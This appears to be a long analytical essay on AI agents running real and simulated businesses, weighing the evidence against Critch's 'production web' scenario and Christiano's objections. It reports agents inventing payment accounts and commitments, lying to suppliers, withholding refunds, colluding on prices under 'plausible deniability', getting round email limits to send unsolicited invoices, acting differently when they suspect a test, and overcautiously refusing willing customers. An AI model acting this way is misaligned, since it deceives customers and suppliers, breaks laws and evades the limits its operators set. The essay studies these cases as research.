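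This kind of progress may not show up in a firm's accounts for some time. If a report is 82% right, a person still has to find and correct the rest, which can take almost as long as writing the report. Epoch has already dropped basic charts from its test because Fable 5.1 usually gets them right the first time, and Epoch now partly automates chart-making in its own work. Anson Ho, a senior researcher there, tried to automate his job in February, and AI failed all of the tasks. He expects that to change by the end of the decade.

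### What three days can show

Few new companies make a profit in their first 77 hours. A company pays for its advertising immediately, but the customers it gains may come back for years. A builder who was happy with his energy report may well need another for his next house. MMM-Bench counted the full cost of finding him but only his first purchase. If two of Rescheck Desk's four sales led to a repeat order without further advertising, the company would earn back everything it had spent, excluding the cost of running the model.

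The ranking also rewards caution. An agent that left all its money in the bank would have beaten all three models, and Astra placed above Fable even though Astra turned customers away and Fable served them. An investor would probably prefer Fable's companies, because their losses at least gave some information about what sells. The owner could close Tacky & Bright, spend less on advertising funeral programmes and put the money into the energy-report company, or copy the energy-report company in other trades.

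The season may have distorted the results too. The test began on 30 November, and at least one company, Santa Picked Up, depended on Christmas. Faisal mentions this as a limitation, along with the small number of companies per model.

But lack of time doesn't explain all of these failures. Astra refused willing customers during the 77 hours because of how it read the delivery rule, and a longer test wouldn't by itself have changed that reading. Neon spent $1,410 and made one sale, which is a poor return even for a first weekend. Andon Labs' café and San Francisco shop have had months to find customers and have still lost money.

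According to Faisal, Andon Labs concludes that the leading models can't yet run a profitable business on their own but are getting close. Rescheck Desk was close, two sales short of covering its costs, but most of the others weren't, as 10 of the 15 companies sold nothing.

The missing human comparison wouldn't be expensive to run. Andon Labs could give fifteen people $1,000 each and the same 77 hours, under the same rules. If several of them made a profit, the sceptics would have much better evidence.

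## Promises an AI business cannot keep, and who pays for them

Customers rely on what a company tells them about prices, payment and delivery. Agents running businesses have often told customers, staff and the public things that weren't true. Many of these were false commitments, meaning promises, prices, payment details or agreements that an agent states as real when they have no basis. They matter for the production web because automated companies could hardly supply each other if none could rely on what the others said.

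### Where false commitments come from

A language model writes a reply by repeatedly adding a token that is likely to come next. If a customer asks where to send money, a fitting reply includes an account name. The model may find the real name in its context window or look it up with a tool. If it does neither, it can still write a name that looks right, and the reply will read the same. The software around the model then sends the reply without checking it against a ledger, a contract or the law, unless a programmer has added that step.

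Anthropic reports that in the spring of 2025 Claudius, the agent that ran its office shop, made up an account on the payment app Venmo and for a time told customers to pay into it.

Accurate records don't always prevent such mistakes. The German consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW took a beauty clinic to court over its website chatbot, which answered questions and booked appointments. According to the judgment, someone asked the chatbot in April 2025 whether the clinic's two directors, known publicly as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick, were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. It said they were. When the person asked which specialist title they held, it said aesthetic medicine, and in reply to a third question it said "aesthetic treatments". Neither man had trained as a specialist, and the last two titles don't exist.

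The clinic said its contractor had trained the chatbot only on the clinic's own web pages, which never called the two directors specialists. If so, the chatbot gave false answers from accurate material. The pages had at some point advertised other doctors' specialist titles, so the chatbot may have confused the directors with those doctors.

Claudius's false statements became much stranger on 31 March 2025. It described a conversation about restocking with someone named Sarah at Andon Labs, but no such person existed. When a real employee pointed this out, it threatened to find another restocking service. It also claimed to have signed its contract with Andon Labs in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' address. The next morning it promised to deliver products itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

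When staff objected that a language model can't wear clothes, Claudius tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. Its notes then recorded a meeting with security, which it had also invented, where it supposedly learned that someone had modified it to believe it was human as an April Fool's joke. After that it went back to work. Anthropic doesn't know what set off the episode or how Claudius recovered, but the false entry shows that an agent's own notes can't serve as an independent check on what it says.

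### Onions, a security guard and some sponsors

In the second phase of Project Vend, the agents had better tools but still nearly entered an illegal contract. Anthropic reports that an engineer asked to lock in a price for onions he would buy in January. Seymour Cash, the AI chief executive, proposed terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 each. The engineer would buy the onions himself, and then one side would pay the other the difference between $0.65 and the actual price. At $0.80 a pound, the shop would have owed him $60.

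The contract was a bet on the price of onions, which the Onion Futures Act of 1958 bans in the United States. Another employee knew this, and Cash cancelled the plan. The arithmetic was correct, so a program that checked only prices and quantities would have approved the contract. Cash was not a safeguard either, because it had written the terms itself.

When an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius also tried to hire that person as its security officer, with an opening offer of $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. It had no authority to employ anyone. Another time, it accepted one employee's unsupported claim about how colleagues had voted on a name for the chief executive, then announced that a staff member called Mihir had been elected to the job. The people overseeing the project had to take the position back.

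In Andon Labs' radio experiment, four AI models ran stations for six months, and one invented commitments from sponsors. According to The Decoder, the station run by xAI's model Grok spoke of deals with "xAI sponsors" and "crypto sponsors" that never existed. Radio presenters often thank sponsors, so such lines fit the kind of text the model was writing. The same station had earlier repeated one weather message every three minutes for 84 days, or about 40,000 times. The station run by GPT was quietly competent by comparison, so the choice of model makes a difference.

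Luna, the manager of Andon Market, has made smaller false statements. PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* reports that Luna told a journalist the shop sold tea, which it doesn't. Luna also claimed to have signed the lease, although signing it legally required a human notary. Luna speaks through a faster and cheaper model than the one it uses for written reasoning. The cheaper model gets confused more easily, so some of these errors may come from saving money on the model.

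Luna's job offers were hasty, but they were real commitments because Andon Labs stood behind them as the legal employer. Good Morning America's *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent* (2026) quotes Petersson as saying that Luna sometimes offered people jobs after about three minutes on the phone. Unless they asked, applicants didn't always learn that they were talking to an AI. Stan quotes Luna as explaining that mentioning it in the listing would probably put off good applicants. Applicants who don't know who is making an offer can't easily judge whether anyone will honour it.

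### Who the courts hold responsible

The best-known ruling on a chatbot's false promise is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket immediately and apply for the reduction within 90 days, but its answer linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt flew from Vancouver to Toronto and back and applied in time, but got no refund.

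To win his claim for negligent misrepresentation, Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed him a duty of care, that its statement was misleading and careless, that he reasonably relied on it, and that he lost money as a result. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The chatbot was part of the airline's website, and customers had no reason to double-check one part of the site against another. Air Canada had to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

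This was a small-claims decision, which doesn't bind other courts. Sookman (2024) regards it as an incremental step from older law about pre-programmed tools. The Higher Regional Court of Hamm took a similar step on 12 May 2026 in the German clinic's case. The clinic argued that its chatbot worked autonomously, so its answers weren't the clinic's own conduct. The judges replied that the clinic had chosen to use the chatbot and could control it, as it showed by easily stopping the false answers after the complaint. They banned the claims and threatened a fine of up to €250,000 for each new violation. According to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), the ruling wasn't final as of June 2026 because the clinic could still appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

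DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) found no comparable decision in the United States by June. But a California law, AB 316, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending against a claim of harm by arguing that the AI caused it autonomously. They can still dispute whether the AI caused the harm or whether anyone could have foreseen it.

A Chinese court reached the opposite result. A chatbot gave a user false information about a university's campus, promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong, and suggested that he sue at the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan and lost in January 2026. The court's reason, quoted by City News Service, was that an AI lacks civil rights and so can't make a legally recognised expression of intent. Ivy Liang, of the law firm Gowling WLG, explains that in China a provider is liable only if it is at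 fault, for example by failing to warn users clearly.

The Canadian and Chinese decisions conflict less than they seem to. The Canadian tribunal compensated a customer who had lost money because a company was careless about its own refund policy. It did not enforce the chatbot's promise as a contract. The Chinese user asked a general chatbot about a campus that the chatbot's company didn't run, and the promised payment was unrelated to any service he was buying.

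A company may also have to honour an agent's promise itself. *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, a law journal article, applies to chatbots the doctrine of apparent authority, which requires that the company's own actions lead a reasonable customer to rely on its agent. A shop that lets an agent set prices and answer customers would find it hard to disown an ordinary quote. It would have a much better case against the customer in Stockholm who invented a 99% discount.

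### Whether automated firms could rely on each other

The sceptic can argue that a firm that can't be trusted to keep its promises can't join a network of trades, however cheap its products are. The problem also grows with the size of the job. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a builder depends on 50 supplier commitments, each with an independent 98% chance of being kept. The chance that all 50 are kept is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%.

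But suppliers can have other systems make the binding commitments instead of their agents. A payment company can generate the customer's payment link, so the money reaches the right account whatever the agent writes. An ordering system can take the item and quantity from the agent, look up the stock and the supplier's delivery date, and write the quote itself. It can then add a digital signature, a code that only the firm's secret key can produce but anyone can verify. If buyers' software ignores unsigned offers, an agent can't commit its firm by inventing a price in an email.

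If such checks caught 19 out of 20 false commitments, the builder's chance of having 50 sound ones would rise from 36% to about 95%. Trade between automated companies should also be easier to check than an office chat about tungsten. Firms have exchanged orders in fixed electronic formats for decades, and automated purchasing doesn't require conversation on either side.

These checks prevent only some failures. The clinic told its chatbot to answer neutrally when a question contained the German word for a specialist, and added a filter that removed the word from the chatbot's answers. This stopped one kind of false claim but did not address the others. A signature proves that a firm made an offer, but not that the offer is legal or that the goods will arrive. Two hospital researchers who tried to buy two mugs from Luna spent about two weeks dealing with emails, failed payment links and contradictory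 instructions, and the mugs arrived broken.

Failures may also be correlated. Anthropic warns that agents based on similar models could go wrong for similar reasons, with effects that spread from one business to another. For the builder, this could mean that more projects involve no false commitments, but that many suppliers occasionally fail at once.

The false commitments in Project Vend are good evidence that nobody should do business based on an agent's unchecked promises, but weak evidence against automated firms trading with each other, because ordinary commerce already has most of the necessary checks.

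### Who bears the loss

A firm has a financial reason to add such checks only if false commitments cost it money. How much they cost varies a good deal between the cases.

| Commitment | Who paid, or would have paid | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Claudius's invented Venmo account | Customers, or the shop if it supplied them anyway | Anthropic reports no amount lost |
| The onion contract | The shop or the engineer, depending on the price | A colleague stopped it |
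| The guard's job at $10 an hour | The worker | A colleague stopped it |
| Luna's two mugs | The buyers, in time and broken goods | The mugs arrived after about two weeks |
| Air Canada's refund | Moffatt, then the airline | The tribunal ordered payment after almost 15 months |
| The promise of 100,000 yuan | The user | The court dismissed his claim |

Claudius's discounts and free tungsten cubes were different, because the shop kept those promises and paid for them. Such losses show up in a firm's accounts, and its owner has a strong reason to stop them. Claudius's payment links protect the shop against unpaid orders and also make customers less likely to send money to an invented account. But a firm can't be counted on to fix every problem that costs only its customers money.

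Courts can shift the cost back to the company, but only when people sue. Suppose a chatbot misleads 1,000 customers, each loses as much as Moffatt did, and one in 50 wins a claim like his. The customers lose about C$651,000 in total, and the company pays out about C$16,000, which may be less than the cost of repairing the chatbot.

A business customer is harder to ignore than an individual one. A company that buys steel will quickly notice if its supplier invents delivery dates, and it has lawyers and can take a large order elsewhere. Automated firms would therefore have stronger reasons to keep their promises to each other than to individual customers and workers. That would fit Critch's story fairly well, since his companies trade smoothly with each other while people lose control of them. But this is only an inference from incentives, and no experiment has tested it.

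Liability also depends on someone having money. Luna has nothing to lose, despite writing in *On Running a Real Business*, "If this store fails, it's my failure". Andon Labs' founders put the rent at roughly $7,500 a month, so the three-year lease comes to about $270,000, far more than the $100,000 Luna received. The landlord and the staff can rely on Luna's commitments because Andon Labs backs them.

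The companies in Make Me a Million-Bench started with only $1,000 each, and the automated organisations in version 1d of Critch's story might have no owner whom a customer could find. A claimant could still sue the software's developer under California's law, but would have to prove that the developer was responsible. Suppliers to such a company could insist on payment in advance, but workers usually have to do the work before they get their wages.

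## What agents do when they are told only to make money

Claudius told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist, but it had made up a plausible name and gained nothing by it. Other agents have deceived people for profit, and their written reasoning shows that they knew the truth. This is the best support for the claim that the incentives in Critch's story are already visible, even while the businesses lose money.

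Andon Labs built its vending machine simulation to find out whether a model could keep a business going for months. Petersson says in his talk *Vending-Bench* that the company began to study misconduct only after Claude Opus 4.6 did things nobody had asked for. Because models often misremember prices, Andon Labs now counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context window at the time or the model's reasoning shows that it invented the number on purpose.

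### Opus 4.6 and the $3.50 refund

In February 2026, Opus 4.6 set a new record on Vending-Bench 2, which simulates a year of running one vending machine. According to Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026), the model was instructed to do "whatever it takes" to maximise its bank balance. The instructions contained nothing about lying or refusing refunds.

The business magazine Inc. reports that the agent offered a customer a $3.50 refund, then decided not to pay it. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* quotes the agent's reasoning that "every dollar matters". The refund was less than the machine's location fee for two days. In a year-end note, the agent listed "Refund Avoidance" among the things that had gone well.

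It gained more by lying to suppliers. It falsely told one that it bought from nobody else, and it invented quotes from competitors. Claude World reports that a false claim of loyalty won it a 40% price cut.

Later models have made more elaborate false claims to suppliers. On day 200 of one run, Claude Opus 5.5 lowered the prices it had paid its previous distributor by about 21% and told a new supplier that those were the prices the distributor had charged. It also said it had done business with that distributor for months, when it had been three weeks. In another run, it was paying $1.35 per soda but told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, a discount it had asked for but not received. The competing supplier matched the $1.00 price.

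Human buyers also bluff about rival quotes, and few people would call them a danger to humanity for it. Some of the agents' other conduct is harder to excuse as bargaining. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that a supplier had forgotten to charge for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. Grok 4.7 received duplicate shipments by mistake and recorded in its notes a standing policy of hiding them.

### Several machines in one place

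In Vending-Bench Arena, a competitive version of the test, the agents each run their own machine at the same location. They can email, trade with and pay one another, but each has its own score. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), customers there almost always choose the cheapest option, so price wars start easily.

An example with invented numbers shows why the agents would want to stop a price war and why it is hard to stop. Two agents each pay $1.00 per drink and together sell 40 drinks a day. If both charge $2.50, each sells 20 and makes $30 a day. If one drops its price to $2.40, it sells all 40 and makes $56 a day, until its rival matches the price and both make $28. If they keep undercutting each other, they end up making almost nothing. Both would gain from agreeing on a minimum price, but either would gain more by breaking the agreement first.

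Price-fixing between competitors is illegal in the United States and most other large economies, but the agents did it anyway. Futurism reported that Opus 4.6 formed a cartel in the Arena and agreed with a rival on the price of water. Opus 4.8 considered whether another agent might report it for collusion, concluded that the rules didn't forbid it, and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%. It also warned a rival that it had much larger reserves for a price war.

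In July 2026, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 competed. Each agent knew that its rivals were AIs, but human pseudonyms hid which models they were, according to the Japanese site TechFeed. Vending Times reports that Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Opus 5 broke eleven agreements, Sol two and K3 one, but Sol finished first with about $7,400, ahead of Opus 5 with about $7,000 and K3 with about $3,200. Opus 5 finished more than a third below what it had averaged when it had the location to itself.

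TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* adds that Opus 5 fabricated supplier bids and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. Days earlier, Anthropic had announced that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. Both findings can be true, because a test made of short exchanges may contain few situations in which lying would help the model, while a simulated year of business has hundreds.

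Claude Fable 5 is the clearest recorded case of a model reasoning its way into collusion. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) covers five Arena games against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, in which only Fable initiated price-fixing. Opus 4.8 accepted invitations to join, but GPT-5.5 never did. Early in one run, Fable ruled out price-fixing in its reasoning as unethical and illegal, "even in a simulation". Later in the same run, it considered proposing a pricing agreement because it could pass as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability". In another case, it planned to sell stock to a competitor to make that competitor dependent on Fable.

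Five games is a very small sample, so the company also counted cartels in other business simulations. Fable 5 formed them in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally inclined to collude, a gap at least that wide would occur by chance about one time in ten. Fable 5 also had more chances to collude because it sent its rivals about six times as many emails. But the share of its emails that dealt with coordination was also more than double Opus 4.8's.

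By September the pattern had changed again. Opus 5 had proposed or joined cartels in all six of its games, but Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times and never took part. Whatever Anthropic changed between the two models reduced collusion, but Opus 5.5 still lied to suppliers and refused refunds.

### Competition under controlled conditions

In the Arena, both the competition and the model vary from game to game, so the results can't separate their effects. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), by Batu El and James Zou of Stanford, comes closer to separating them. They trained language models to win over simulated audiences who chose between competing messages. In the sales task, a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. In a simulated election, a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation. Deception increased even though the models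 were instructed to stay truthful.

This is the closest experimental match to the selection in Critch's story. The models learned from whichever messages the audience preferred, so deception could spread without anyone wanting it. But the simulated customers never experienced the consequences of their purchases. Real customers who feel cheated can stop buying or warn others, which would make some of the deception unprofitable.

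In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had two agents based on GPT-4 set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. They told the agents to seek long-run profit and gave them no way to message each other. The agents settled on prices above the competitive level. When the researchers added a reminder that undercutting a rival usually brings more sales, prices fell but stayed above that level.

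Agents can therefore keep prices high without writing anything that a regulator could call an agreement. Blocking their emails would have prevented the cartels in the Arena, but it wouldn't have helped in this experiment. The effect of one added sentence also suggests that an owner could unintentionally raise prices for customers by wording the instructions differently.

### Invoices and emails to real people

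In Bottleneck Labs' trial, seven agents dealt with real people. The agent that ran on Qwen 3.8 checked public code for faults and emailed free reports to the code's owners to try to sell them a fuller audit. When it reached its email limit, it paid for a second mail service and sent 113 more messages before that service blocked it too.

The agent then found that the payment company Stripe itself emails customers when a business invoices them. Bottleneck Labs reports that the agent sent 50 invoices of $49 to $599, totaling $12,350, to people who had ordered nothing. In its reasoning, the agent considered whether this was too aggressive, but concluded that an invoice was "a legitimate sales action" because the recipients had already received a free audit.

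The agent running on Grok 4.5 got around its email limit in the same way and sent invoices for $81. It had collected about 780 job seekers' addresses from threads on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, and advertised its CV service to them. One recipient complained publicly of getting about three emails a day.

Calling all of this fraud would go too far, because both agents seem to have used invoices mainly to deliver advertisements, and neither pretended that the recipient had ordered the work. But a person who receives a bill for $599 may still pay it or worry about it. The two cases are also more informative than one would be, because models from different companies reached the same workaround independently.

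An agent may also mislead the owner of the business. Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* describes the earlier trial, in which Sol ran an iPhone app and was told to grow the business as much as possible. After failing to place advertisements, Sol ordered 50 testers for $99.50 and offered them an incentive to pay for the app, in effect buying its own customers. The account ended the day $99.50 lower. In the last 12 hours, Sol also changed the app's price six times, finally making it free.

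The same agent could be considerate. Before advertising to a patient support group, it wrote to the founder for permission, which he gave. When a bot check then kept the agent out of the forum, it asked him to post the message for it, and he agreed.

### Whether better agents behave worse

If more competent agents misbehaved more, the failures of today's AI-run businesses would be reassuring only until agents improved. The single-player scores and the reports on conduct don't show such a simple relationship.

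| Model | Average balance on Vending-Bench 2 | Conduct in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it hadn't paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Joined cartels in all six Arena games, invented supplier bids |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Cartels, lies about refunds |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds |
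| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | Proposed a minimum price, then undercut it |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds, rejected collusion |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Cartels, lies to suppliers, withheld refunds |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Quoted real prices, never accepted collusion |

The models at the top and bottom of the table have the cleanest records. GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 in the Arena without using Opus 4.7's tactics, according to Blockchain News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena*. That report relies on a post by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which makes GPT-5.5, but Andon Labs also reported that GPT-5.5 behaved well.

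Competence probably makes some misconduct possible. A model that can't remember what it paid can't invent a convincing price history. The Claude models' reasons for behaving well also changed. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older and weaker model, refused to collude because it thought integrity mattered more than short-term gains. When Opus 4.8 turned down such an offer, it seemed to fear punishment. Andon Labs found a similar pattern in Fable 5, which would lie and collude but refused to commit insurance fraud even when testers pushed it to. The company cautiously suggests that Fable may refuse only the misconduct that others could easily detect.

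The owner's incentives matter more for Critch's argument than the correlation does. GPT-6 Astra's average was $1,087 higher than GPT-6 Sol's, but a simulated year cost $810 in fees with Astra and $104 with Sol. After fees, the honest model's lead was only

1,087 − (810 − 104) = $381

which is well within the margin of $1,074 that Andon Labs gives for Astra's score alone. An owner who looked only at the accounts would have almost no reason to prefer the model that never lied. Nor would the owner have a reason to prefer the liar, so honesty costs little at the top of this leaderboard.

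### The training that Anthropic removed

Opus 4.8 earned much less than Opus 4.7. It also stopped deceiving suppliers and fixed prices less often, so the drop looks like a more direct case of good conduct reducing earnings. But Petersson attributes the drop to Anthropic leaving out a part of the model's training meant to develop business skills, an omission Anthropic itself reported.

Anthropic did drop the component, which had covered business skills and resistance to hostile agents, after finding that it had contributed to misbehaviour. Opus 4.8's mistakes fit this explanation well. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, including more than $9,000 in one run for a worthless "membership", and it accepted supplier prices about twice as high.

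But Andon Labs also found a simpler cause. At its maximum reasoning setting, Opus 4.8 wrote about five times as much reasoning as at the next setting down, so its context window filled up sooner and it summarised its records more than twice as often. At the lower setting it did much better, though still worse than Opus 4.7. The missing training may explain the remaining gap, but nobody outside Anthropic can compare the same model with and without that training.

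If Petersson is right, one piece of training made the model a better trader but also less honest. A developer that removes such training gives up performance, and a competitor that keeps it can sell a more profitable agent. Anthropic removed it anyway, so competitive pressure didn't prevent the change in this case. Its models have also sometimes improved in both profit and conduct, since Opus 5.5 earned more than Fable 5.1 and rejected every cartel. It is therefore doubtful that good business sense has to come with bad conduct.

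### Restraint, and the suspicion of being tested

The agents that started real companies in Make Me a Million-Bench lost business by holding back. Fable 5.2 refused to enter a false birth date, and Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra wouldn't accept websites' terms of service. Many human founders would have done both without hesitating.

Part of this restraint came from the rules, which banned unsolicited messages and required easy refunds. But the rules don't explain the birth date, and they didn't require Astra to avoid terms of service.

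Another possible explanation is that the agents knew the customers were real. In the simulation, Fable 5 considered skipping a refund because the customer was "part of the simulation anyway". If models cheat only people they believe to be imaginary, the cartels and false quotes are weak evidence of how they would run real companies. But Qwen and Grok spammed people whose real addresses they had found on public websites, which is evidence against relying on models to treat real people better.

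Suspecting a test can also make an agent too cautious. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, reports that Fable 5.2 recognised Vending-Bench 2 and recalled details from its paper. It suspected a trap when a supplier went out of business and took customers' complaints for test questions. It placed small orders, missed the wholesale discounts and came twelfth. Petersson's method of copying a real business and continuing it in simulation makes models less suspicious, at least for the first few exchanges. The method could therefore show how many of these lies agents would still tell if they believed the customer existed.

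### Who wrote the profit motive

An obvious objection is that the agents did what the experimenters asked, and that a person with the same orders might cut corners too. In its published instructions for Vending-Bench 2, Andon Labs tells the agent that it will be "judged solely" on its bank balance. For some Arena games with Claude Mythos Preview, the instructions also included a threat to shut down less profitable agents.

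Owners would also tell an agent to make money, but most would add other instructions. A shop's owner can lose a licence or end up in court, and an employee usually knows that "maximise profit" doesn't include stealing from the supplier. The tests include the owner's wish for profit but leave out the fear of consequences, so they probably overstate how much the same models would misbehave if they were given a company handbook.

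The objection goes too far if it blames only the wording, because models given the same task behave very differently. GPT-5.5 quoted real prices where Opus 4.7 invented them, though both could have learned from their training that a good employee is expected to be honest. *Moloch's Bargain* also gives a reason to doubt that an instruction to be honest would be enough. An easy test would be to run the same simulated year with one extra sentence forbidding deception, and compare the lies and profits in the two runs.

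### Christiano's objection

Paul Christiano raised a deeper problem in a 2021 comment on Critch's essay. A firm whose AI does what its shareholders want can automate completely, trade with other automated firms and produce as efficiently as any of them. Competition forces it to produce, but doesn't determine what the owners do with the proceeds. Christiano asked at what point such a firm would start using its resources against its owners. If food and oxygen ran short, he would expect its AI to work as hard to secure them for the owners as to secure electricity for the factories, and he would consider a failure to do so a fault in the AI.

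In Critch's answer, the directors lose control even though the AI chief executive obeys them throughout. At first the AI meets the board regularly, which keeps its decisions close to what the directors want. But the meetings slow the company down, and rivals have stopped holding them. The directors therefore tell the AI to carry on without them, perhaps after it has warned that its decisions will suit them less well. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but none manages to arrange it.

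He also argues that an AI's alignment with its owners is a matter of degree, and that small shortfalls add up. A system that stays aligned with probability 0.9999 at each step has about a 37% chance of staying aligned for 10,000 steps in a row, and practically no chance for a million.

Christiano was not persuaded, because he considers an AI that keeps its owner content with each decision while drifting from what the owner really wants a standard example of a misaligned system. Another commenter suggested that the two men disagree about the check-ups on the AI. The problem is competition if checking stays easy but takes too much time, and technical if checking becomes harder as the AI grows more capable.

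They also disagree about how much a firm gives up by looking after people. Christiano imagined an economy in which owners reinvest 99% of their income on average, while one owner reinvests 95% and spends the rest. By the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold, he estimated, that owner's share has fallen by about half. If wealth grows in proportion to the fraction reinvested, the loss is even smaller, because the owner keeps

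10,000^(0.95 ÷ 0.99 − 1) ≈ 0.69

or 69% of the original share. Critch accepts that the long-run cost is tiny. His worry is the early period, when a small advantage in speed could let companies that ignore human interests overtake the rest before anyone arranges a truce.

Carl Shulman, a researcher who joined the discussion, doubted that governments would let this happen. By his figures, the United States, its NATO allies, Japan and China together make up roughly 40% of the world's economy, and the computing industry is even more concentrated. He argued that faithful AI advisers would warn the leaders of these powers that the race was about to kill them. Critch still put the chance of a fatal race between two or more cultures this century at 10% or more.

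The business simulations support Christiano on one important point, that it makes sense to look for the fault in the agents. Opus 4.6 withheld refunds and Opus 5.5 invented its price history in runs where they had no rivals and were told only to make money. Competition therefore wasn't necessary for these lies, and GPT-6 Astra did best without lying.

These cases support Christiano less on another point. The agents mostly cheated customers and suppliers, and the money went to the owner's account. The firm Christiano describes serves its shareholders, but an AI could serve them faithfully while treating everyone else badly, and most people hold few shares. Only a few cases, such as the invoices that Bottleneck Labs had to void and the customers that Sol tried to buy, also went against the owner's interests.

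None of this tests Critch's answer. He describes directors leaving step by step under pressure from other firms, but the experimenters removed the directors from the beginning.

### Where the evidence bears on the story

The conduct of these agents bears mostly on the fourth link, the claim that what automated companies pursue departs from what people need. An agent that treats a customer's refund as a loss to avoid is protecting its balance at the customer's expense. This departure is mild, because the machine still had to sell drinks that people wanted. In Critch's story, the serious harm begins when companies no longer need human customers.

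Price-fixing doesn't fit Critch's scenario well. In that scenario, antitrust authorities don't object to the companies because their goods are so cheap, while a cartel raises prices and breaks existing laws. Price-fixing also weakens the competitive pressure that is supposed to drive the process. But Critch told Christiano that he expects automated firms to bargain successfully over simple objectives, such as production, and to fail over complicated ones, such as protecting human values. The cartels resemble the successful bargains, since a minimum price for water is a very simple objective and the agents agreed on one within a few emails.

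The Arena provides only a little evidence for the third link, that automated firms come to trade mainly with each other. Agents could make deals with each other without human help, but they had no human competitors to choose instead. Opus 5 also broke eleven agreements, which would give other firms a reason not to buy from it.

The second link, that competition makes firms adopt AI, remains almost untested. Andon Labs and Bottleneck Labs put agents in charge to see what would happen, and no rival forced them to.

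## Whether companies hand decisions to AI before it can run a business alone

Competitive pressure acts on companies that already have rivals, customers and human managers. Critch's story begins when such a company buys software to advise its managers. Andon Market skipped this stage because it never had a human manager to replace.

The shop still tests something the story needs later, since the companies in the production web eventually run without people. But software can be worth buying long before anyone could safely leave it in charge. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a manager needs 60 minutes to plan the week's orders. Software drafts the plan at once, she takes 20 minutes to check it, and three drafts in ten are so bad that she has to start again. On average she spends

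20 + 0.3 × 60 = 38 minutes

so the software saves her more than a third of her time. An agent that placed the same orders unchecked would get three weeks in ten badly wrong, and the business might not survive it. The saving does depend on quick checking. If she needed 45 minutes to check each draft, the average would be 63 minutes and she would do better without the software.

Some companies already automate one function at a time. Fortune reports that the restaurant chain Chipotle used a bot named Ava Cado to cut its hiring time from 12 days to four. Luna hires people too, but if Ava Cado failed, Chipotle would still have its restaurants, customers and human managers.

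Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs has suggested a test closer to Critch's story than a kiosk is. According to Lichtenberg, he advises large companies to build a "shadow copy" of themselves, let an AI run it alongside the real company, and look for where it fails. The AI would work with an established firm's customers and accounts. However, suppliers would never receive the copy's offers and staff would never object to its plans, so someone would have to guess how they would have responded. The test would be better at showing which functions an AI could take over than how the whole company would do.

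### Fear of falling behind

Estimates of how fast AI is spreading through ordinary companies depend on how adoption is defined. By the measure in *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026), adoption among large American companies has more than quadrupled from 5% in 2022, with technology firms far ahead of the rest. In a US Census Bureau survey from October 2025, only 10% of respondents had used AI to produce goods or services in the previous two weeks. The bureau then changed the question to cover any business function, so its later figures aren't comparable.

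Many companies adopt AI because they think their rivals will. The technology site Tech.co surveyed more than 1,000 executives and managers and found that 58% of businesses using AI had started because of pressure from competitors. *Most AI Spending Due to Fear of Falling Behind, According to IBM* (Mousicos, 2025) reports that most executives in an IBM survey were spending on AI to stay ahead despite poor returns. *PH firms rush AI spending over fear of falling behind* (The Manila Times, 2026) reports that 73% of Philippine chief executives told IBM they were investing in some technologies before fully understanding their value.

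The pressure to invest in AI seems to be strongest where chief executives are least confident that it will pay off. BCG (2026) found that about three-quarters of chief executives in India and Greater China were confident that it would, compared with 52% in the United States and 44% in Britain. Western chief executives were more likely to say that their companies were investing to avoid falling behind or because they felt pressure.

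The pressure in these surveys differs somewhat from the one Critch describes. In his story, companies that hold back lose business to faster rivals. The executives surveyed mostly fear losing business, and they could fear this even if no rival had yet gained anything from AI. IBM and BCG also sell technology or advice to worried executives, which is a reason for some caution about their surveys.

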